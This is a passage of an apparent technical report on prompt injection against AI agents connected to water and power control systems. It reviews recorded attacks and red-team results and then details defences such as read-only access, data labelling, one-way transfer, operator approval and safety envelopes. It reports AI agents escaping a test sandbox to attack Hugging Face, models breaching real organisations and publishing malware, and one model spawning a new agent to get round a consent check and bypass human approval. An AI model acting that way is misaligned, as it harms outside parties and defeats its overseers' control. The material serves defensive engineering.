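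The largest recent wave of attacks began on 27 July 2026. Three days later, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that water utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks. According to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026), the attackers reached two series of Rockwell PLCs over the internet, changed their network addresses and set passwords on them. Utilities could no longer monitor the connected equipment and in some cases could no longer control it. Reported effects included flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

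The consequences varied. In Braham, Minnesota, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped working, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). A water tower saved one town's supply, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). South St. Paul lost some automated controls but kept its services running under established contingency procedures, the city said in a statement carried by MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). Michigan reported attacks on nine systems and said all were working safely, according to Construction Dive.

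The FBI and EPA explain the variation partly by what each PLC did. Losing a controller that only monitors a tank is a nuisance, but losing one that runs a pump can interrupt supply unless staff can operate the pump by hand. The effect of an injected command would also depend on what the controller does. However, most of the July attackers' reported actions changed the controllers' settings rather than process values. An agent with access to an engineer's programming software might have been able to repeat those actions, but one that could only call `write_tag` could not have done so unless the utility had also exposed those settings as tags.

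One victim found altered PLC programs after noticing discrepancies at several sites. The FBI and EPA also warn that when an outside contractor has set up many utilities the same way, attackers who succeed at one can repeat the attack at the others. If a contractor installed the same AI connector at all its customers' sites, a single planted text might likewise work at each of them.

Two attacks in Colorado in August more closely resemble misuse of a SCADA connector. Attackers changed pumping cycles, altered equipment settings and disabled alarms and remote access at two small utilities before operators regained control, according to statements from the governor's office in RedState's *IT Breach at New Colorado Water System* (2026). The intrusions did not affect water quality. An agent with write access might change pumping cycles or disable alarms in the same way, but here too the public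 account leaves out how the attackers got in.

TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* gives CISA's count for a single month, while RedState reports an EPA count of more than 100 systems in 12 states over the year to September. Both counts can be right if most of the attacks happened in July. "Targeted" also covers systems that kept working, so neither total is a count of floods or water outages.

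None of the official accounts of these water attacks describes a role for AI. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) discusses the attacks alongside the warning about AI-generated scripts, under a headline about AI "supercharging" hacks. However, the scripts were for Siemens controllers, and the FBI had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell controllers. AI may have helped the July attackers prepare, but the FBI and EPA announcement does not mention it.

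Less is publicly known about the British power plant. Sabin cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke in and prompted a four-day shutdown that didn't affect the country's wider power supply. Help Net Security describes it as a gas-turbine plant and says nobody has publicly attributed the attack to AI. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin in August that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. It isn't clear whether the hackers stopped the turbine or the operator shut it down as a precaution, so the outage isn't evidence for any particular step of an injection attack.

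The attack on Poland's grid is much better documented, though it did not interrupt power or heat. On 29 December 2025, Russian attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar sites, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Ginter and colleagues, drawing on a report by Poland's national computer emergency team, write that the attackers had administrator rights on the sites' firewalls. The attackers loaded corrupt firmware onto some devices, deleted essential files from others and wiped operators' computers. Several of the devices still had default accounts or passwords.

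Ginter and colleagues call the attack a near miss and leave it out of the 57 because generation continued. They are inconsistent about the damage. In one place they say that devices became permanently unusable, and in another that the Polish report does not settle this. The Polish team concluded that losing all 30 sites at once would not have affected the national grid.

The most relevant detail for prompt injection is that the attackers had to take over the firewalls, whereas a hijacked agent could use a connection the firewalls already allow. But the attack did not test any part of the injection path, and it destroyed software on devices, which is well beyond what a tool for writing tags can do.

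### Agents that broke in without planted text

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

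In a related case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, an opinion piece by Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, argues that infrastructure operators should treat the two companies' incidents as near misses. He describes them as side effects of attempts to reach another goal, with no sign of malicious use. "Near miss" seems too strong for industry, because none of these accounts describes an agent inside a control system. The incidents are still evidence against the assumption that an agent will use its tools only for what its user asked.

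The recorded incidents are relevant to the later steps of the path. The agents issued unauthorised tool calls, and software carried them out on systems that belonged to outsiders. The incidents do not show whether planted text would have had the same result. OpenAI's agents read one another's messages, which is a little closer to injection than it first appears, but the messages came from other agents in the same test, not from an attacker who had hidden them in a document.

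Scanning suppliers' documents for hidden instructions, as a plant might, would not have stopped agents that decided to break in without such instructions. Restricting what the agents could reach might have stopped them if the restriction had held, but they broke in even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

### Where the evidence overlaps

The table groups the cases in the order discussed above. "None reported" means that the public accounts do not mention a role for AI or a physical effect, though there may have been one.

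| Date | Place | Route in | Role of AI | Physical effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Office software (EchoLeak) | Hidden text in an email | Target of the injection | None reported | Collard |
| January 2026 | Monterrey, Mexico | Office network, then failed password guesses at a gateway | Planned the attack and wrote its tools | None reported | Dragos |
| August 2026 (warning) | US sites with Siemens PLCs | Exposed or poorly protected controllers | Wrote attack scripts | None reported | NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA |
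| January 2024 | Muleshoe, Texas | Guessed password | None reported | Tank overflowed | Hammer |
| 2025 | Norwegian dam | Internet-exposed controls | None reported | Floodgates opened | Ginter and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Poland | Firewalls, default accounts | None reported | Control devices disabled; power and heat continued | Ginter and colleagues |
| From 27 July 2026 | Water utilities in at least seven US states | Internet-exposed PLCs | None reported | Flooding, loss of pressure | FBI and EPA |
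| Summer 2026 | UK power plant | Unknown | None reported | Four-day shutdown | Sabin |
| August 2026 | Two Colorado water utilities | Not disclosed | None reported | Changed pumping cycles, disabled alarms | RedState |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Agents left a test environment | Carried out the attack | None reported | METR |
| From April 2026 | Three organisations | Misconfigured tests | Carried out the attacks | None reported | Anadolu Agency |

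No recorded incident combines planted text with a physical effect. The incidents that damaged or disrupted equipment had no reported AI involvement, and those in which AI clearly played a part stopped at office systems or at preparation for a later attack. Evidence from outside the laboratory gives some support to each half of the path from planted text to physical effect, but only demonstrations have shown a plant's own AI agent turning an outsider's text into a write command.

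In the Muleshoe incident, a bad command overfilled a tank, but the attackers could watch the screen and try again. An injected agent may get only one attempt, at a time the attacker doesn't choose, and may refuse to carry out the command. Multiplying the probability that an injection reaches the agent by the probability that a bad command causes damage would therefore not give the probability of the whole attack.

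### Why attackers may not have needed injection

Attackers have had easier options than prompt injection. Hammer concludes from a review of US records that every confirmed cyber incident at a water plant, pipeline or power facility came through an "open door", such as a shared password, a factory default or a remote login left on. In November 2023, for example, attackers reached a controller at a water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that still had its factory password, widely reported as 1111. At least 75 controllers of the same make were compromised in the US, according to the official advisory that followed.

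Little had changed by 2026. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attacks in March and in Minnesota hit small utilities whose controllers were exposed to the internet with default passwords. He called them "very low-hanging fruit". Braham's mayor, Nate George, told The Bond Buyer that the attackers got in through two internet ports that many of the state's water systems used.

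Ginter and colleagues expect even state-backed attackers to choose the cheapest method that works, partly because a sophisticated one loses its value once defenders have seen it. On that view, the lack of injection cases reflects attackers' alternatives more than how well injection works. Direct access also lets the attacker see at once whether a command was accepted, whereas a poisoned service bulletin might sit unread for weeks or go to an engineer who has no agent.

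These advantages depend on utilities leaving PLCs on the public internet with weak passwords. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to fix both problems, which would have blocked the reported route into the July victims. Neither fix would stop a prompt injection in a bulletin that an engineer opens on a permitted laptop. If utilities follow the advice but also give AI agents write access, injection would become more attractive to attackers.

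## Filters, permissions and human approval

To try to stop a planted sentence from changing a setpoint, the water utility can choose a model that resists such text, restrict what the agent may write, design the network so that commands cannot enter the plant, and require a person to approve each change. Choosing a resistant model takes the least work, but its protection is the hardest to guarantee.

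### Training and filters

Developers attack models to train them to resist injection. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again until it reaches a goal such as stealing data. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red and a set of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. A model rewarded only for resisting attacks could learn to ignore all documents.

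OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut one item's price to $0.50, list an expensive item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. Training models on such attacks helps. One method fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works less than 10% of the time on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

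Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes two kinds of filter that work alongside the model. A probe checks each tool result, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it, and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. At the utility, the probe might catch the hidden sentence in the supplier's bulletin, and the classifier might catch the call to `write_tag`.

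Harmful commands are harder for a classifier to detect in a plant than in an office, because many of them are also routine commands. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, points out that text-based guardrails do not check whether an action respects physical limits. Without a tank's height, for example, a classifier has little basis for allowing a level setpoint of 4 metres but blocking one of 6, which would overflow the tank.

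Filters also raise false alarms. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose the utility's agent reads 10,000 documents a year, one of them contains planted text, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would see about 100 false alarms for each real one, and might soon release flagged documents without reading them.

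### Success rates in 2026

The results for Fable 5.1 vary widely from test to test. The security company Gray Swan ran the benchmark in the first two rows and supplied the attacker for the next two.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of known attacks | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Same benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
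| Coding, with an attacker trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer's windows, with an attacker trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing, with attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes |

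The benchmark's 1,804 attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to hijack other models. Anthropic excludes from its comparison any model those competitions targeted, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. The 0.1% therefore measures resistance to attacks that nobody wrote for Fable 5.1. The attacker in the coding test had practised on the same 40 scenarios and eventually succeeded in nearly all of them.

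Anthropic calls the coding test highly permissive because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That objection is fair for a bespoke system, but anyone can download an open-source SCADA connector, pair it with the same commercial model the utility uses and test attacks privately, much as veganmosfet did with a mock-up of WinCC. The utility would see only the final attack, not the earlier attempts.

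In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that a separate filter flags as possible hacking. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter against hacking therefore weakened the defence against prompt injection. A utility could have the same problem if, for example, its engineers asked the agent about a security patch for a PLC.

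Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. On the benchmark in the table, 4.8% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a figure of 2.0% for the same model from two months earlier. The reported benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between, so a score can get worse because the attacks improve.

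*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure that OpenAI published on 7 October. It implies that about 2.9% of indirect injections succeed against GPT-6 Sol, compared with 0.01% of direct ones. The figure is second-hand and can't be compared with Gray Swan's, which counts successes within a stated number of attempts. OpenAI's tests have sometimes been narrow. VentureBeat noted that the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, covered only known attacks against connectors.

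A plant may not be running any of these models. In Gray Swan's comparison, between 24% and 53% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against most of the non-Claude models, and 9.2% succeeded against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Cheaper models can also be more vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted the benchmark's attacks less well than Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. An isolated plant can't call a cloud model and would probably run an open-weight one. In the November experiments, a single hidden text defeated four open-weight models.

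### A hundred attempts

A low success rate is reassuring only if the attacker has few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. If a better model cuts the success rate tenfold, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance. That is a real burden if someone has to write a convincing service bulletin for each attempt, but almost none if a program generates the texts.

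Real injection attempts aren't independent of one another. The table compares the formula with rates measured for a 2025 model, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured 63% matches the example above only by coincidence, since the single-attempt rates differ. The formula is close for ten attempts but much too pessimistic for a hundred, probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others are nearly immune. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing one of the nearly immune ones.

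The formula also doesn't hold when an attacker sends one bulletin to 100 utilities that use the same agent, because the text may well work on most of them or may fail on all of them. The average number of successes is the same as with independent attempts, but the worst case is many tanks overflowing on the same day. Anthropic makes a similar point about a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes.

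An attacker who can respond to the model has a further advantage. In a Cisco study of hostile prompts typed directly into models, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.7% of single prompts but 24.7% of longer conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. An attacker who hides a prompt in a bulletin can't respond to the model, so this applies mainly to an assistant that corresponds with outsiders.

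Adding a filter helps less when it misses the same attacks as the other defences. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probe and the tool-call classifier independently. In the stronger coding test, turning on the probes cut the attack success rate by a factor of five for Opus 5 but only by about 1.2 for Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning. Many of the attacks that got past Sonnet 5 evidently also got past the probes.

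### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

David C, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks developers may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The best case on the other side is that nobody needs a proof. If automated attackers keep finding weaknesses before criminals do, and each weakness becomes training material, successful attacks could become too rare to matter. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Two months later, Opus 5 with safeguards withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, and in September Fable 5.1 withstood those in a new set of 110.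 OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) adds that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is why OpenAI built a stronger attacker.

Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, zero successes would still be consistent with as many as 2.7% of such scenarios being vulnerable (at 95% confidence). They were not a random sample, and the attacks were first developed against Opus 4.7 and then reused, which weakens the evidence further. The coding test shows what can happen when a more capable attacker has practised on the same scenarios. PromptArmor, a security company with its own benchmark to promote, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have hijacked frontier models from every provider during long office tasks.

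The recent results support the optimists' view that attacks seldom succeed, but also David C's view that nobody can rule them out. An office might accept the remaining risk, but a plant has to consider what the agent could do when the model fails, which benchmarks of the model don't measure. Cisco's researchers likewise conclude that the security perimeter "has to move outside the model".

### Read-only access and short lists

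An agent can't misuse write access that its account doesn't have. Under the usual principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its job requires, which for most plant assistants means read-only access by default. The SCADA account or the connector has to enforce this restriction, because an attacker can overcome an instruction in the system prompt, as happened with all six models in the November experiments.

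An agent with read-only access can explain an alarm or draft a pumping schedule, but somebody has to enter the result, so the utility loses some of the automation it may have bought the agent for. The agent can still give the operator false advice.

If the utility does want the agent to write, it can list the tags the agent may change and refuse all others. If the list contains only `TANK1_SETPOINT`, the eleven-minute attack on the tank fails, because it relied on putting the pump in manual mode and setting the inflow directly. The agent could still write an absurd setpoint, so the plant also needs numeric limits on commands. Mode switches, alarm thresholds and trip settings should stay off the list, because changing them can disable other protections. The list can also block useful changes in unusual situations. For example, if a pump fails and the operator wants the agent to reroute water,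 the valve she needs may not be on the list.

The utility can also divide the work between an agent that reads outside documents but has no plant tools and another that can write setpoints but never sees the documents. The calendar attack on Gemini got past a similar division because the agents exchanged ordinary text. To prevent this, software between the two agents should pass on only fixed fields that can't hold a sentence, such as a pump number, a date and a choice between "in service" and "out of service".

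An attacker could still plant a false date, and the commanding agent might then plan to do without a pump that works. That is much less dangerous than planting arbitrary instructions. However, the agents lose any information the fields don't cover, such as a note that the pump is fine but noisy above a certain speed.

Asking agents to respect the division is not enough. While monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which one agent refused a job because a message from another agent did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 reasoned that the same instruction might count as the user's if it appeared in a new agent's opening prompt, so it started a new agent. Such workarounds appeared in less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and nobody had planted any text. But a program that labels the source of every message would have prevented the relabelling, whatever the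 model's reasoning.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control applies that idea to everything an agent handles. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, for example as "operator" or "outside document", and keeps the label when the data is copied or combined. A rule specifies which tools the data may influence, based on its label. If the bulletin contains the number 40 and the agent tries to write it to the setpoint, the software blocks the call because the value is labelled "outside document".

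Microsoft has developed a system of this kind called FIDES, which, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, prevents indirect prompt injection deterministically. A trained model resists an attack with some probability, while a rule on labels gives the same answer every time, even if an attacker rewords the hidden sentence, since rewording doesn't change its label.

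Labelling a language model's output is harder than labelling a single number, because the model mixes its inputs. Once the model has read the bulletin, the hidden sentence may have influenced any later output, including a setpoint that doesn't appear in the bulletin. The cautious rule is to label everything the model produces from then on as "outside document", so that the agent loses its write tool until it starts a new session without the bulletin. A less restrictive design has the agent commit to its sequence of tool calls before it opens the bulletin, so the text can supply values for those calls but can't add new ones.

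Both designs interfere with legitimate work, because some outside documents ought to change settings. A genuine bulletin might warn that a pump's bearings wear out above a certain speed, and the engineer might want the agent to lower the limit. The labels can't distinguish this from an attack, since both begin with a supplier's text and end in a write. Somebody has to read the recommendation and take responsibility for it. Data tracking can't replace human approval, but it can limit approval to the calls that an outsider might have influenced.

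Tracking also depends on accurate labels. If the utility labels its maintenance log "internal" but contractors can write in it, their text gets the trust intended for text written by staff.

### Sending data out without letting commands in

Most agents don't need a connection into the plant to read its data. CISA and its partners prefer "push-based or brokered architectures", in which the plant sends out the readings the AI needs without giving the AI standing access to the control network. They also recommend sending data to business networks by one-way transfer, through an audited staging area.

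At the utility, a program inside the plant could send levels and flows to an office server every minute, and the agent would read that copy. A hijacked agent could still call `write_tag`, but the calls would not reach the SCADA server. The utility can enforce this one-way flow with a firewall rule or a data diode, a device that physically transmits in only one direction. A diode costs more and complicates the use of software that needs replies, but nobody can reverse it by changing a setting.

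The diode works regardless of what the agent has read or which model it uses, and it also blocks the agent's own errors. But bad commands can still reach the plant in other ways. The engineer's laptop may still have its remote maintenance link, an assistant installed inside the plant is already behind the diode, and people can type in whatever the agent recommends.

One-way transfer removes most of a cloud optimiser's convenience. If the optimiser issues a new tank level every fifteen minutes but cannot send it into the control network, an operator has to enter 96 values a day by hand. The utility could instead ask for one schedule each afternoon, have someone check it, and load it for the night. This would keep much of the saving from cheap electricity, because prices and demand are often predictable a day ahead, but the optimiser could no longer react to sudden changes.

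### What the operator needs to see

An operator asked to approve `write_tag("TANK1_SETPOINT", 4.0)` can't judge the change from the command alone. She also needs to know its likely effect on the tank and why the agent requested it. The table gives an example of the information that could accompany a request to raise the level from three metres to four.

| What she sees | Example | Where it should come from |
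|---|---|---|
| The exact change | Tank 1 setpoint from 3.0 to 4.0 metres | The tool call |
| The state of the process | Level 3.0 metres, pump in automatic mode | The control system, bypassing the agent |
| The expected result | Level reaches 4.0 metres in about six minutes; rim at 5.0 | A calculation outside the model |
| What led to the request | The operator's instruction, plus a supplier's bulletin opened two minutes earlier | The agent program's log |
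| How to reverse it | Restore 3.0 metres | The control system |

The sources matter because a hijacked model would also write a misleading explanation. If the approval box shows only the model's summary, the attacker's text can make the model describe the change as a routine correction the supplier requested. A bulletin in the log would at least give the operator a reason to ask why a request for a summary had led to a write. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor or their own senses.

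Even a well-designed approval request loses its value if it appears too often. An optimiser that asks for approval every fifteen minutes produces about 35,000 requests a year. If one of them is malicious, the operator may approve tens of thousands of sensible changes before she sees it, and learn from each that approving is safe. In the WinCC experiment, the user had already clicked "always accept". Asking only about changes outside the normal pattern reduces the burden, but an attacker who knows the pattern can stay within it. Approving a whole day's schedule at once reduces the number of decisions to 365 a year, but each one covers 96 values.

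Software developers have a similar problem, and some products now address it by involving people less. The default permission mode in Anthropic's coding agent uses the classifier described above to block dangerous calls. This may well be safer than relying on a person who approves everything. It is less suitable for controlling a pump, because the classifier doesn't use the state of the tank to classify calls as dangerous.

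The model's behaviour can also weaken approval. In Anthropic's tests, the model underlying Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass the need for human approval, and more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. The connector should therefore enforce approval before it sends a write, because a model that is only instructed to ask first may not do so.

Human approval also works only when the process can wait for it. An operator can take time over a setpoint change because the tank stays at three metres in the meantime. But if the utility relies on the agent to stop the pump when the tank is filling too fast, the level keeps rising while the agent waits for approval. A pressure surge in a pipe would be over before the operator had read the request. The utility could instead let the agent act while somebody watches, but the operator would then have only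 the time between a visible symptom and the damage to intervene. An agent shouldn't be the main protection for a process that moves too fast for human approval.

### The December 2025 guidance

In guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and seven other agencies wrote that plants "almost certainly" should not let LLMs or similar AI make safety decisions in OT. They cite concerns about reliability, including the risk of hallucination. Prompt injection would be another reason, but the guidance mentions it only once, as an example in a table of risks, and doesn't explain how planted text could reach equipment.

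"Safety" in the guidance means functional safety, so this advice clearly covers an agent that decides whether to override a trip. It applies less clearly to an optimiser that picks tomorrow's tank level, which is an ordinary operating decision unless the level is high enough to cause a flood. Other parts of the guidance cover that case: the agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in.

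They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching. The utility's PLC can hold the tank at a fixed level without the optimiser, so falling back means returning to a known safe setpoint rather than keeping the last one the agent wrote. The utility also needs to keep staff who can run the pumps by hand. But a fallback triggered by poor performance might not respond to an injection, because a hijacked agent can perform normally until it makes the one harmful write. The utility would need a switch that an operator can use on suspicion alone.

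The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal obligations, so a plant that gives an agent unrestricted write access breaks no rule by ignoring it. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly designed for IT environments, which leaves a plant with few detailed requirements to adopt instead. A utility can still use contracts to make parts of the advice binding on its suppliers. The agencies recommend requiring vendors to disclose the AI features in their products, report signs that the AI can take inappropriate action, and let the operator switch those features off.

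## Safety envelopes between the model and the controller

A permission list controls which tags an agent can write to, but not the values it writes. To limit those values, the water utility needs a safety envelope, which is the set of states and commands that a checker outside the model allows. The checker is a small program on the only route from the agent to the PLC. It reads the proposed command and the plant's state, such as the tank level and pump mode. It never receives the supplier's bulletin, the conversation or the agent's reasons.

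The checker receives only the tag name and the number, so arguments in the text cannot affect its decision. An attacker may claim in hidden text that the supplier has approved 40 metres, but the checker still rejects 40 because it is over the limit. The checker is also deterministic, like the rules on data labels, so it rejects every repeated attempt to write 40.

### Limits, rate caps and stages

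Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey on AI threats, recommends checking an AI's setpoints against equipment specifications, as control systems already do with operators' input. According to Help Net Security, he would also add checks between the AI and the controller to reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

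The table applies these checks to the tank and adds a rule for the stage of operation. The numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | At the tank | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Setpoint between 1 and 4 metres | A setpoint of 40 | 4 metres at the wrong time |
| Cap on rate of change | At most 0.25 metres in any 15 minutes | A jump from 1.5 to 4 | A slow drift to 4 |
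| Flag for unusual values | Notify the operator below 2 metres | Nothing by itself | A low setpoint, if she ignores the notice |
| Stage of operation | No pump start during maintenance | Starting a pump that somebody is repairing | A start when the recorded stage is wrong |
| Sign-off | A person approves any change to the limits | An agent widening its own envelope | A change approved without reading |

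A rate cap has to limit the total change over a period. If it checked each write separately, an agent could send ten small increases in a minute and produce the same jump as one large increase. The checker therefore has to keep a record of the changes it has already accepted.

The envelope also needs a rule for handling values outside the allowed range. It could reject a setpoint of 40 or reduce it to 4, the top of the range, but reducing it would still let an attacker fill the tank to that level. Rejection keeps the old setpoint and leaves a clear record of the request for 40. For a pump speed that changes from second to second, reduction often makes more sense because the old speed may no longer be suitable.

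Stage rules cover commands that are harmful only at certain times, such as the pump start in the salary letter. The checker should read the stage from the PLC's program or from a switch that a technician turns, never from the agent's description. If the agent can write the tag that records maintenance, it can mark maintenance as finished while the technician is still at the pump.

### Handing over to a simple controller

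The rules above check commands, whereas runtime assurance monitors the process and takes control from an untrusted program before the process becomes unsafe. Feng and colleagues recommend runtime assurance for robots, together with hardware safeguards.

The best-known form of safety envelope is the Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller, which may be too complicated for anyone to verify, normally operates the equipment. A monitor watches the process and switches to a trusted controller if the process gets too close to a limit. The trusted controller is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

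At the utility, the untrusted controller might be an agent that sets the pump's flow minute byminute. The trusted controller could be a few lines in the PLC that start the pump below 2.8 metres and stop it above 3.2. The monitor only has to check the level, not identify what caused it.

The monitor has to act early enough. Suppose the water level must never pass 4 metres, the monitor checks it every 10 seconds, and the pump takes 20 seconds to stop. In the worst case, water enters at 0.05 m³ per second for 30 seconds with no outflow. The level then rises by 15 centimetres, so the monitor has to hand over at 3.85 metres, or lower if the sensor can be wrong by a few centimetres.

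Returning control to the agent is harder. If the agent regains control as soon as the level falls, it can drive the level up again, so a person should first find out what happened. But requiring that review means an attacker can take the agent out of service with one bad command. The utility can tolerate this because the trusted controller runs the tank as it did before the agent was installed. A plant that depends on AI for a process no simple program can run has no trusted controller to fall back on.

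### A limit that tightens as the tank fills

Simplex leaves the agent free until the handover and then removes all its control. A control barrier function restricts it gradually. An engineer chooses a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and γ (gamma) is a positive constant that the engineer also chooses. The function h measures the remaining margin, and the condition limits how fast that margin can shrink. The limit gets stricter as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. A process that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, provided that the filter has correct information and a permitted command always exists.

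For the tank, take 4 metres as the limit, so h = 4 − L, where L is the level in metres, and let γ be 0.002 per second. The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the level rises, which is the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the 10 m² base. The condition becomes

inflow ≤ outflow + 10 × 0.002 × (4 − L)

With the daytime outflow of 0.02 m³ per second, the filter gives these limits.

| Level | Margin h | Highest inflow allowed | Fastest rise |
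|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.050 m³/s | 18 cm a minute |
| 3.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.040 m³/s | 12 cm a minute |
| 3.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.030 m³/s | 6 cm a minute |
| 3.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.022 m³/s | 1.2 cm a minute |
| 4.0 m | 0 | 0.020 m³/s | None |

When the tank level is 3 metres, the hijacked agent requests a flow of 0.05 m³ per second and the filter reduces it to 0.04. At 3.9 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.022. The tank overflows after 11 minutes without the filter, but with it the level takes 19 minutes to reach 3.9 metres and never quite reaches 4.

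The filter slows an operator with a good reason to fill the tank just as much. Without it, the pump would bring the level to 3.9 metres in five minutes. A larger γ would slow her less. At 0.01 per second, the filter wouldn't change the request until the level reached 3.7 metres, but it would then have less room to compensate for a pump that responds slowly.

The filter also has to keep working after the agent has sent its command. Suppose a gateway applied the formula once, when the agent made its tool call, and passed on a fixed inflow of 0.04. The level would rise steadily and the tank would overflow after 17 minutes, only six minutes later than without a filter. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) call one-off checks before execution "fundamentally insufficient" for this kind of reason in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically. The utility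 should run the filter in the PLC or next to it and recalculate every few seconds. Demand can also change quickly. If customers stopped drawing water when the level was at 3.9 metres, an unadjusted inflow of 0.022 would take it past 4 metres in 45 seconds.

This function doesn't prevent the tank from emptying, so the engineer can add another, h = L − 1, which sets a minimum inflow as the level falls towards 1 metre. At 1.5 metres, it would override a command to stop the pump and keep at least 0.01 m³ per second flowing. A filter that can start a pump needs its own stage rule so that it doesn't start the pump while somebody is repairing it.

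### False readings, unknown demand and editable limits

A false number can mislead the filter, even though text can't. If the level reading sticks at 3 metres, the filter keeps allowing 0.04 m³ per second and the tank overflows after 17 minutes, as it did with the one-off check. The formula is correct throughout, and the filter's log shows no violation.

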